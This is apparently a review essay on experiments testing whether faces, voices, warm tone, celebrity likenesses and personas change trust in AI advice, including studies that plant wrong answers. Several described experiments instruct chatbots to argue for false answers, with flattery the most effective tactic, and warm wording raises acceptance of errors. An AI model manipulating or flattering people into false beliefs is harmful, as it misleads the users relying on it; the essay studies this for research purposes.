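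In *Talking body*, participants watched a video of a person interacting with either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, which spoke in one of four voices of increasing human-likeness. Both the body and the voice changed how human-like the machine seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. This was true of both the kind of trust people place in each other (competence, benevolence and integrity) and the kind they place in tools (reliability, functionality and helpfulness). So a machine can seem more human without seeming more trustworthy, although watching a robot in a video is not quite the same as having an avatar answer your own question.

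When ratings do differ, the face doesn't always score higher. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a virtual human with a voice alone, both running on language models. On ten-point scales, participants rated their trust at 7.5 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human. The gap was wider for effectiveness, which they rated at 8.15 for the voice and 7.2 for the virtual human. These scores are weak evidence at most, because they are simple averages and the difference in trust is about a quarter of the spread in the ratings.

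In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched videos of a medical avatar in a hospital uniform, with its answers also written at the bottom of the screen. The text contributed most to their trust and the uniform least. This may be because the sound was not always clear and the text let people check what the avatar had said. Even so, a company with a limited budget might do better to give its avatar subtitles than a uniform.

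One study found a much larger effect than these. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* had 80 people rate medical agents with three levels of human-like appearance. Appearance accounted for 90% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained, and a share that large is very rare in psychology. But each person rated every version, and people who see three faces in a row can work out what the researchers are varying and judge each face against the others. The 17 people in the SAM follow-up likewise saw a large difference that students who saw only one picture did not report. Such designs are good for finding out which face people prefer, but poor for estimating how much a face changes trust when people see only that one.

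A face may also change how people respond to what an AI says. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 university students a short scripted session with a human-like or machine-like AI counsellor. The counsellor disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about its own feelings. Appearance alone had no significant effect on trust, and students rated the machine-like counsellor as more authentic. With the machine-like counsellor, intimacy was highest when it disclosed a little and fell when it disclosed a lot, and trust moved in the same direction. With the human-like one, ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. If this pattern holds, a face could make people more tolerant of a machine that claims to have feelings. That would matter for a counselling app, though hardly at all for refund advice.

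### A photo, a name and a friendly tone

The largest of these experiments tested separately three cues that designers usually combine. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot's picture was a photograph of a person or an image of a computer, and its name was "David" or a bot code. Its manner was either friendly and chatty, with dots on the screen to suggest it was thinking, or distant and procedural. Each person used one of the eight possible combinations.

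None of the cues, alone or combined, significantly changed cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, or affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill. This null result is informative because the sample was large. With roughly 630 people on each side of each comparison, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

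The cues made the chatbot seem slightly more human-like. The friendly manner raised those ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and the photograph by 0.13, while the name "David" had no effect by itself. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues affect trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human-like. But the researchers randomized only the cues, not how human-like people found the chatbot. People who already like chatbots may find them both more human and more trustworthy, which would produce the same correlation even if the cues had no effect on trust.

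Even if the indirect route is entirely real, the photograph's effect on affective trust would be only about 0.08 standard deviations (0.13 multiplied by the correlation of 0.59). An effect that small would be hard to detect even with 1,256 people, and hard for a company to notice.

Reani and colleagues also asked how risky it would be to follow the investment advice, and whether the answer depended on what people thought they knew about finance. Among people who rated their knowledge as low, those who saw the chatbot as more human-like had more cognitive trust in it, and in turn saw less risk in the advice. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness lowered the risk rating by 0.093 points along this path. Among people who rated their knowledge as high, the figure was 0.060, so knowledge weakened the link without removing it. (The paper's abstract describes the indirect effect for knowledgeable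 people as positive, but its regressions give a negative one.)

Among knowledgeable people, human-likeness also had a direct link to higher risk ratings, separate from trust. Each extra point of human-likeness went with a risk rating 0.161 points higher, which more than cancelled the reassuring effect. The direct link was close to zero among people with little knowledge. People who know about investing may be wary of a chatbot that acts like a chummy adviser. However, the test of whether knowledge changes the direct link was not statistically significant, so this part of the result is shaky. The chatbot's advice also had no known right answer, so we can't tell whether the wary or the reassured participants were closer to the truth.

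### A realistic face or a cartoon

Suppose the company decides to give Maya a face. The usual argument for making it a cartoon is Mori's uncanny valley, and in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag expected viewers to rate cartoon avatars as more trustworthy than realistic ones. They showed 491 people in Germany a one-minute video in which an AI avatar described research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The avatar was male or female and either realistic or cartoon-like, always with the same script. Viewers then rated the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence on five-point scales.

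The realistic avatars scored modestly higher on benevolence and integrity, and only slightly higher on expertise. Realism accounted for 4.1% of the variation in benevolence ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 2.6% for integrity and 1.1% for expertise.

Even that slight advantage in expertise depends on one of the videos. The cartoon man received the highest expertise rating of the four avatars, 3.91, and the cartoon woman received by far the lowest, 3.44. Each combination had only one video, so the low rating could reflect a prejudice against female experts that a cartoon style brings out, or just an unconvincing drawing. Many viewers chose "don't know" for some of the ratings, and only about 400 of the 491 entered the main analyses. In a pretest, people had found it hard to say whether an avatar was sincere or fair.

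The experiment barely tests the uncanny valley, although Baake and colleagues present the result as evidence against it. The "realistic" avatars scored only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the cartoons. The realistic avatars may have fallen well short of the near-human likeness at which Mori expected affection to drop, and Baake and colleagues themselves suggest that the avatars may not have been realistic enough to cause unease. Two levels of realism are also too few to show a dip in a curve.

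*Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants and sorted the avatars into low, medium and high realism. Highly realistic avatars seemed more trustworthy than the least realistic ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the medium level did not differ significantly from either. Medium-realism avatars ranked as the eeriest, as the uncanny valley predicts, but none of the differences in eeriness were significant. The evidence therefore slightly favours realistic faces for trust and doesn't settle whether there is an uncanny valley.

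The preference for realism may also depend on whether viewers know what they are looking at. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) describes an experiment in which 650 American adults imagined that they had just had a dental implant and watched a video about aftercare. A real woman, a nearly photographic avatar or an animated avatar gave the same instructions. Some viewers of each avatar learned beforehand that AI had made the video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist.

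| Average likelihood (1 to 7) | Follow the instructions | Return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Realistic avatar, no label | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Animated avatar, no label | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Realistic avatar, AI label | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Animated avatar, AI label | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Without a label, the animated avatar scored lower than the real person on both questions, by 0.28 standard deviations for following the instructions and 0.53 for returning to the dentist. With a label, the two avatars scored about the same. Benadof and colleagues designed their experiment to compare each avatar with the real person, not the labelled avatars with each other, so this pattern in the averages needs its own test. If the pattern is real, realism helps mainly when it lets people mistake the speaker for a human. Baake and colleagues didn't label their avatars, but users of an AI system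 usually know that it is one, so for them the choice between a photograph and a drawing may matter less than either experiment suggests.

The face's apparent sex had small and inconsistent effects. Viewers in Baake and colleagues' experiment rated male avatars as slightly more expert. In a second dental experiment with 256 people, women were somewhat more willing to follow instructions from a male avatar (6.69) than from a female one (6.37), though this result was borderline. Men showed no clear preference. *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes job interviews with a photorealistic AI interviewer. Candidates looked more closely at a face whose skin colour differed from their own, but their trust was high whether or not the avatar matched them.

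### An AI face or a real person

In the dental videos, the realistic avatar without a label persuaded people to follow the instructions about as well as the real woman did. The researchers had set in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent, and the result fell within that margin, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Viewers understood the instructions about equally well in every version, and those who watched the real woman averaged 4.69 out of 5 on a quiz. The label had no clear effect on following the instructions, but it made people less willing to return to the dentist. Perhaps they still thought the advice was sound but disliked a dentist using a machine to give it.

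However, almost everyone said they would follow the instructions. The average rating was 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for a better presenter to raise it.

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message encouraging them either to have a mammogram or to start psychotherapy. In half the cases, a human physician or psychotherapist delivered the message. In the other half, a hyper-realistic avatar of the same professional delivered the same words, with a clear statement that it was an AI assistant.

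The women trusted the avatar less, giving it 5.08 out of 7 compared with 5.73 for the human, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They also rated its message as slightly less accurate, at 5.25 and 5.64. Yet their intention to act on the advice did not fall. It averaged 4.82 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human. (The women supposedly found the avatar eerier as well, but the published averages point the other way, perhaps because of how the researchers scored the scale.)

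Sartore and Signori call the two intentions statistically equivalent, although they report only that the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from their averages gives some support for equivalence. It suggests that the avatar lowered intention by at most about 0.3 points, if at all, which is less than it lowered trust.

That average combines two topics, mammograms and psychotherapy, for which the avatar's effect on intention differed significantly. A calculation from the published statistics suggests that the avatar raised intention by nearly half a point for one topic and lowered it by about 0.3 points for the other. The paper doesn't report the averages that would show which topic was which, and a health service would want to know this before using the avatar for either one.

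Sartore and Signori argue that when a message concerns a possible cancer, people think about the message and stop caring who delivers it. That is plausible, but they included no low-stakes message for comparison. They also point out that other researchers have found AI avatars less persuasive than humans about cancer screening, and suggest that their own result differed because open disclosure let people acknowledge the machine and move on. The dental experiment offers little support for that idea, because the unlabelled realistic avatar had no significant negative effect and labelling it made people less willing to come back.

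In Sartore and Signori's experiment, the artificial face and the label "artificial intelligence" always appeared together, so the label alone could explain the drop in trust. Showing a human physician's photograph with the same label would have helped separate the two effects.

Studies without a comparison group can't show whether an avatar changes how much people trust what it says. In a Mayo Clinic pilot reported in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), surgical patients watched an AI avatar of a surgeon explain how to look after themselves after an operation. All of the patients found the avatar trustworthy and hardly any found it eerie, but they might have trusted a leaflet from the same clinic just as much.

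### Famous faces

When an avatar copies a particular person, viewers' opinions of that person affect how they judge the avatar. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Iowa State University, tested digital copies of celebrities as customer service agents in two experiments. People judged an agent with a celebrity's likeness to be more capable, benevolent and trustworthy than one without, and engaged with it more, even though the likeness did not improve the service. This happened whether they were dealing with an AI or with a human operating the avatar.

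The celebrity's likeness also softened people's reactions when the agent made mistakes. *Celebrity at Your Service*, an earlier conference paper that used a digital Hugh Jackman, also found that customers forgave celebrity agents more readily than unknown ones. Customers thought AI-controlled agents were less benevolent than human-controlled ones, but they were more willing to use the service when an AI controlled the agent.

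The most worrying result among these face studies is that users were more forgiving of errors when the system had a famous face. According to the expectation-violation account, a face that suggests competence should make an error more disappointing, but the famous face had the opposite effect. An error is the best evidence most users ever get that a system is unreliable. If a familiar actor's smile leads people to discount that evidence, they will be slower to learn when to doubt the system. However, they may be right to overlook a single error by a system that is usually accurate, and trust ratings don't measure whether they went on to accept more wrong answers.

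These results are consistent with the null results for SAM and the investment chatbot. Those experiments added an unfamiliar face, while the celebrity experiments added a face with a reputation. A hospital that put its best-known surgeon's face on a chatbot would be closer to the celebrity experiments, even if the surgeon had never checked any of the chatbot's answers.

### Faces and accuracy in the same experiment

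Very few experiments have varied both the face and the accuracy of the advice. Students in the periscope experiment saw both good and bad advice, but SAM's overall accuracy was 50% for everyone. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only five studies of human-like features, averaging 197 participants each. The experiments among them gave mixed results.

*AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (Zhang and Abdullah, 2026) reports three experiments with 832 people in China. In the first, 286 people consulted one of three versions of an AI adviser about investing 30,000 yuan. One version had an abstract icon and formal language, another had a cartoon face, a nickname and a chatty tone, and the third had a photograph, a personal name and a warm manner. For half of each group, the adviser also behaved inconsistently by repeating a question,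 giving a reply that didn't fit the conversation and recommending something that partly clashed with the person's stated attitude to risk. Financial planners who didn't know what participants had chosen picked the best option, and the researchers scored each decision by how close it came to that option.

Across the experiments, people felt closer to the more human-like advisers, trusted them more warmly and relied on them more. When a human-like adviser behaved inconsistently, people became less certain about it and examined its advice more carefully. Decision outcomes were best when the adviser was moderately human-like, which would favour a modestly charming cartoon Maya.

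It is unclear how much the face itself mattered, because the picture, name and tone all changed together. The much larger investment study by Reani and colleagues found that the picture had little effect. Only one of the three planted faults made the advice worse, and the other two were glitches that anyone might notice. A single score for decision quality also doesn't distinguish people who accepted bad advice from people who rejected good advice.

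In *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, Qi, Wang and Tang (2026) tested three kinds of digital human, including copies of celebrities and of experts, each at different levels of intelligence. They studied what people bought, though, and a more intelligent shop assistant isn't necessarily more accurate.

Talay's doctoral project at Leeds University Business School, described in *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?*, has the most suitable design. In the planned experiment, participants act as recruiters and choose between job candidates with help from an AI assistant, which is either a human-like avatar or a basic chatbot and has either high or low accuracy. Talay plans to record how much participants say they trust the assistant, how often they follow its recommendations, how quickly they decide, and signs of stress in their skin and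 heartbeat. Comparing the two levels of accuracy would show whether the avatar only makes people follow more recommendations or also makes them worse at matching their trust to the assistant's accuracy. Talay does not appear to have published any results yet.

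## Experiments that give people wrong answers in different tones and personas

The rating experiments don't show whether people who liked a face or a voice went on to believe something false. To find out, researchers can decide in advance which answers will be wrong and record whether participants accept them. A participant who accepts a planted error has by definition relied on the system too much, whatever they say about trusting it. If the experiment also includes right answers, researchers can measure both halves of the acceptance test, which are how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

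The wrong answers in these experiments have to be hard to spot, or participants would reject them whatever the chatbot's tone or persona. Researchers therefore choose questions on which people know little or hold mistaken beliefs, so participants probably accept more wrong answers than they would in everyday use. The acceptance rates are more useful for comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one than for estimating how many shoppers would believe a wrong refund deadline.

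### Wrong answers from a chatbot with no persona

People accept many wrong answers from a chatbot that has no face, name or special manner. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Some participants worked alone. Others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. Everyone could say "I don't know".

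In the last experiment, people who worked alone with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the questions, got 27% right and got about 38% wrong. People who saw the AI's answer declined only 1%, got 7% right and got about 92% wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

The researchers scored whether people answered and whether they were correct, not whether each answer matched the AI's, so these figures only approximate acceptance rates. But few explanations other than people accepting the AI's answers could account for a jump from 38% to 92%.

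Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers had chosen the questions to make the model fail, and someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe its answers. When the researchers tried three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how accurate people expect AI to be than of poor judgement. They also included almost no right advice, so they can't show whether people were telling good answers from bad.

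Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave the AI the harder task of talking people out of answers they already held. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make things up.

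In the third of their four experiments, with 420 students, the final discussion was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The students were 95% sure of their answer on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong one. In the four earlier discussions, it had been either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. Half of the groups saw only a one-line message stating the supposed answer instead of having a conversation.

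| Students who gave up a correct answer | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |

In 38% to 48% of the conversations, students who got no feedback abandoned an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with about 3% expected by chance. The chatbot's track record made no significant difference to them, because they could not reliably tell what it was.

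Overall, a conversation persuaded 42% of students and a one-line message 17%. That gap suggests that the conversational form matters a great deal even without a persona, but a conversation also contains arguments, so tone can't explain the whole difference. A chatbot that has made a mistake also doesn't usually try to win an argument, so the ordinary risk for someone with a firm belief probably lies between the two figures. The risk is much higher for someone with a weak belief. When Jones and colleagues used the questions that students were least sure of and gave no feedback, the chatbot succeeded about 89% of the time, compared with roughly 40% expected from guessing.

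In their last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and each argued for true answers half the time in the final discussion. People accepted 78% of the AI's true claims and 63% of its false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. They were much more inclined to accept what the AI told them (bias, c, was −0.55 with the AI and about zero with a human). They may also have been worse at telling when the AI was right (discrimination, d', was 0.44 against 0.83), but that difference was small enough to be chance.

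Berger and colleagues' ten datasets also counted only cases where the person and the machine disagreed. People in those datasets were about as bad at telling good advice from bad as participants here, but they mostly stuck to their own view, while participants here mostly gave way. The tasks differed in many respects, but one likely reason is that this AI could argue back. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who were members of the public with no special knowledge of physics.

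Trust in the AI started high. On the first disagreement, before anyone had seen its record, GPT-5 won 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. When people already believe a system this readily, adding a persona can't increase acceptance much, so its effect is harder to detect. Across the four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. This suggests that tone may matter, although advisers may also find more to praise in people who are already starting to agree with them.

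### The same errors in a warm tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the facts the same. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones.

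Some participants got answers from a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers from a warm chatbot, rewritten with emojis and emotional words, starting with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also write to the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (logistic regression coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). The effect was almost as large for right answers, but it was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (0.66, p = 0.057). But when the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no significant effect on whether participants got the question right (−0.29, p = 0.347).

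People could agree with more wrong answers without becoming clearly less accurate because each question had four options. Someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick one of the two other wrong ones. If warmth leads that person to agree with the chatbot instead, agreement rises while accuracy stays the same. Accuracy falls only when warmth leads people to give up the right option.

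The published coefficients allow a rough reconstruction for a typical participant and question:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong: person picks its answer | 35% | 53% |
| Chatbot wrong: person picks the right answer | 15% | 12% |
| Chatbot wrong: person picks another wrong answer | 50% | 35% |
| Chatbot right: person picks its answer | 75% | 85% |

On these figures, warmth increased agreement with wrong answers by 18 percentage points, but most of that increase came from people who would have been wrong anyway. The share of people who chose the right answer fell by only about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy coefficient runs from about −0.88 to +0.30, which includes both a serious loss of accuracy and a modest gain, so the non-significant result doesn't show that warmth was harmless.

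The warm chatbot seems to have made people more agreeable in general, whether it was right or wrong. In the reconstruction, d' barely changes, from about 1.06 to 0.98, while c falls from −0.15 to −0.56. Maya's face had much the same effect in the invented example. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, which they find especially worrying. But the two effects, 0.72 and 0.66, are nearly the same size, and the fact that one falls just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it is not evidence that they differ.

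In the same reconstruction, the warm chatbot's users gave slightly more correct answers overall, because they gained more by accepting right answers than they lost by accepting wrong ones. The overall effect on accuracy was not significant either (0.18, p = 0.225). A designer could count this in favour of warmth, but only for questions where accepting a wrong answer does no more harm than rejecting a right one.

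There are three reasons to treat all these coefficients as approximate. The regressions adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the experiment. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, the adjustment removed part of the effect they were looking for. The neutral chatbot also scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared two fairly warm chatbots. And one of the "wrong" answers was arguable. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, but Yazan and colleagues counted France's recognition of it as a basic human right in 2009 as the correct answer. Participants did far worse on that question than on any other.

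Hardly any participants seemed to notice the chatbot's tone. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust it, seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was frequently wrong despite being so cheerful. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing. The answers fit that conclusion, but people often leave things they noticed out of a short written comment.

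### Chatty health advice and an outgoing financial adviser

Liao and Sundar tested a broader change of style with false health claims. They told 477 participants that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. Some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

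People found the false information more credible in the conversational style. Participants were randomly assigned to a style, so the style caused the difference. However, the experiment measured belief with a rating, and someone who rates the ginger claim as slightly less ridiculous hasn't necessarily accepted it, let alone acted on it. The experiment also included no true health claims. A conversational style might have raised belief in those just as much, as the warm tone apparently did for Yazan's participants.

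The reason for the effect is also unsettled. The journal article attributes it to a weakening of the negative machine heuristic. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, which reports the same design and number of participants, attributes it to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine might help in either case, while a warning about what machines do badly would address only the first.

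In both of these experiments, the researchers controlled how good the answers were. In Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, the quality of the advice varied with the persona. Sixty-four people in a laboratory played the part of an investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. They discussed a series of companies with an AI adviser and rated each one as an investment. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited each investor, so the researchers could check how good the participants' choices were.

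Some participants compared a personalised adviser with a standard one, and the rest compared two advisers with different personalities. One of these was extroverted, agreeable and open, while the other was conscientious, more neurotic and low in those three traits. People preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and placed more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

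The experiment can't show that the adviser's charm kept people from noticing its poor advice, because quality and personality changed together. The instructions for the extroverted adviser also made it low in conscientiousness, which could easily produce careless advice. People may have liked its manner and failed to notice the carelessness, or they may have liked something about the advice itself, such as simpler explanations. Separating these possibilities would require giving the same advice in two different manners, as Yazan and colleagues did. The experiment had few participants and no real money at stake, so its result is best taken as a warning that a persona can change what a system tells people as well as how it sounds, and that users won't necessarily prefer the better adviser.

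A much larger experiment found no effect of human-like wording on trust. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a manuscript from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency in a building. Viewers' trust averaged about 4.8 out of 7 whether the chatbot wrote like a person or like a machine. Telling viewers that the chatbot was right about 75% of the time made no significant difference either.

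This null result limits the claim that friendly wording always builds trust, but it doesn't contradict Yazan's finding. Kellij and Kerstholt planted no errors, and their participants watched someone else's conversation instead of having their own. Participants also rated the human-like version as only slightly more human than the other version (3.09 versus 2.86 on a five-point scale). People in an emergency may also pay little attention to tone.

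Viewers remembered slightly more of what the machine-like chatbot had told the responder, perhaps because it used fewer words. This side result deserves a follow-up, because people who forget what a chatbot told them can't notice when it contradicts itself. Padding an answer with friendly phrases could therefore make errors harder to catch, even if it doesn't increase trust.

### Calling it a companion, or giving it a name

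A company can also give an AI system a character through what it tells people about the system beforehand. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. In a study with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, than the other groups did. A second study with 604 people nine months later found the same.

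The second study also tested reliance. Participants answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones came with an explanation that contradicted itself. For example, Theta might state that people can dive at a sunken city and then add that the authorities have banned diving there.

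The companion video made people think of AI as more like a mind, but it didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow its answers. They agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video, 75.1% for the machine video and 74.4% for the tool video. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the study could have missed a small effect but not a large one. This is some of the best evidence that people can see AI as more humanlike without relying on it more. It also casts doubt on Reani and colleagues' inference from their investment chatbot that cues raise trust by making a system seem human.

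However, Theta behaved identically in every group. A system that acts like a companion, for example by remembering the user's birthday or asking how an interview went, could have effects that a short video about language models doesn't.

Participants were poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, whichever video they saw. They agreed with 79.7% of its wrong answers and 70.7% of its right ones, so their d', which measures this ability, was slightly below zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that people held mistaken beliefs about some of the questions, so Theta's wrong answers often confirmed what they already thought. Agreement of that kind isn't really reliance, and changing the persona would do little to reduce it.

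There is less evidence on names and job titles than on tone. The nearest examples are the name "David" on Reani and colleagues' investment chatbot and the medical-sounding username on Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's forum page, but neither experiment isolates the effect of a name or title on whether people believe errors. Jones, Yazan, Marcoccia, Liao and their colleagues all planted errors, but none varied a name or title.

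A title such as "AI pharmacist" needs its own test because, unlike a smile or an emoji, it implies competence. If the system is more accurate about medicines than a general chatbot, people are right to believe it more. An experimenter would have to give the same title to an accurate system and an inaccurate one, and see whether people still noticed the difference in accuracy.

### Whether checking and feedback help

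Yazan's participants could check any answer with a click, and many did. Only 13% neither wrote to the chatbot nor opened another page at any point. Whether people checked depended far more on their habits than on the answers they saw. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Overall, participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, or a neutral chatbot than a warm one. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

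Opening more web pages wasn't associated with greater accuracy either. This was a hard test for web search, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. A shopper checking a refund deadline, by contrast, will usually find it in the shop's terms. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and the researchers recommend doing so. Yet the same people did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so it may just be that skilled users tend to consult them. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

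Liao and Sundar built the check into the chatbot. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before going on, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not help. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and that nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

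People who click an optional button may already have had doubts, so their lower trust doesn't prove that clicking caused it. The compulsory button is a fairer test because participants were randomly assigned to use it. But every health claim was false, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a button that helped people spot errors from one that made them doubt everything. Before adding such a button, a company needs to know how it affects trust in true answers.

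People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In some groups, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for "I don't know". When consulting the AI was optional, people in these groups asked for its answer less often, in one experiment an average of 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the payments doubled the share of correct responses from 7% to 14%, but about 79% were still wrong. At those rates, people who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents over six questions, while people who worked alone would lose about 4 cents.

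Chen's machine video helped people notice when Theta contradicted itself. People in every group were less likely to follow Theta's self-contradictory answers, and those who had watched the machine video were the least likely, at 57% compared with 62% on average. This scepticism could not improve accuracy in the experiment, because Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. It would help outside the laboratory to the extent that real systems contradict themselves more when they are wrong.

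Immediate feedback had the largest effect. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues set up, it more than halved a chatbot's success at persuading students when the chatbot had always been wrong. But it also made a chatbot that had always been right much more persuasive the one time it argued for a false answer, because the students had calibrated their trust to its record.

People get the least feedback like this on the questions where they need it most. A shopper who asks about the refund deadline for a kettle learns whether the answer was right when she tries to return it. But someone who asks whether a headache needs a doctor, and feels better the next day, may never find out whether the advice was good.

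## Experiments that measure money, decisions and changed opinions

People ask AI systems many questions whose answers researchers can't mark right or wrong, such as which company to invest in or whether a city should spend more on flood defences. Researchers can still record how much money people hand over after hearing from the AI, whether they reverse a decision, or how far their opinion moves. But when no option is correct, someone who moves towards the AI's view has been influenced but not necessarily misled, and the acceptance test's hit and false-alarm rates don't apply.

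### A trust game in six countries

The strongest evidence against a general effect of human-like design is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research project with 3,500 participants. In the first of its two studies, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food. Almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 76% said they would like an even more human-like chatbot.

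When asked about consciousness in a questionnaire, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote instead about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%). These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the comments, and the two human coders who checked it often disagreed with each other. But sorting errors can't explain such a wide gap between 75% and 0.5%. The gap suggests that people form beliefs about machine minds partly because they are asked about them.

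Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these comments to build the chatbots for their second study, which had 400 participants in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each chatbot had either a human-like or a machine-like design. The human-like design had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, an informal tone, replies of uneven length and human-like typing delays. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and answered promptly in a steady, neutral style. Separately, the chatbot was either sociable, with warmth, empathy and follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task. Each participant chatted with one of the four versions and knew that it was a language model.

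Participants then played a trust game, a standard exercise in experimental economics. Each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much of it to return. If *x* is the number of points sent and *y* the number returned, the participant ends up with:

payoff = (100 − x) + y

A participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. The participant finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns 90, but only 40 if it returns nothing. Sending points leaves the participant better off only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so those who sent any were betting that it would return enough despite that goal.

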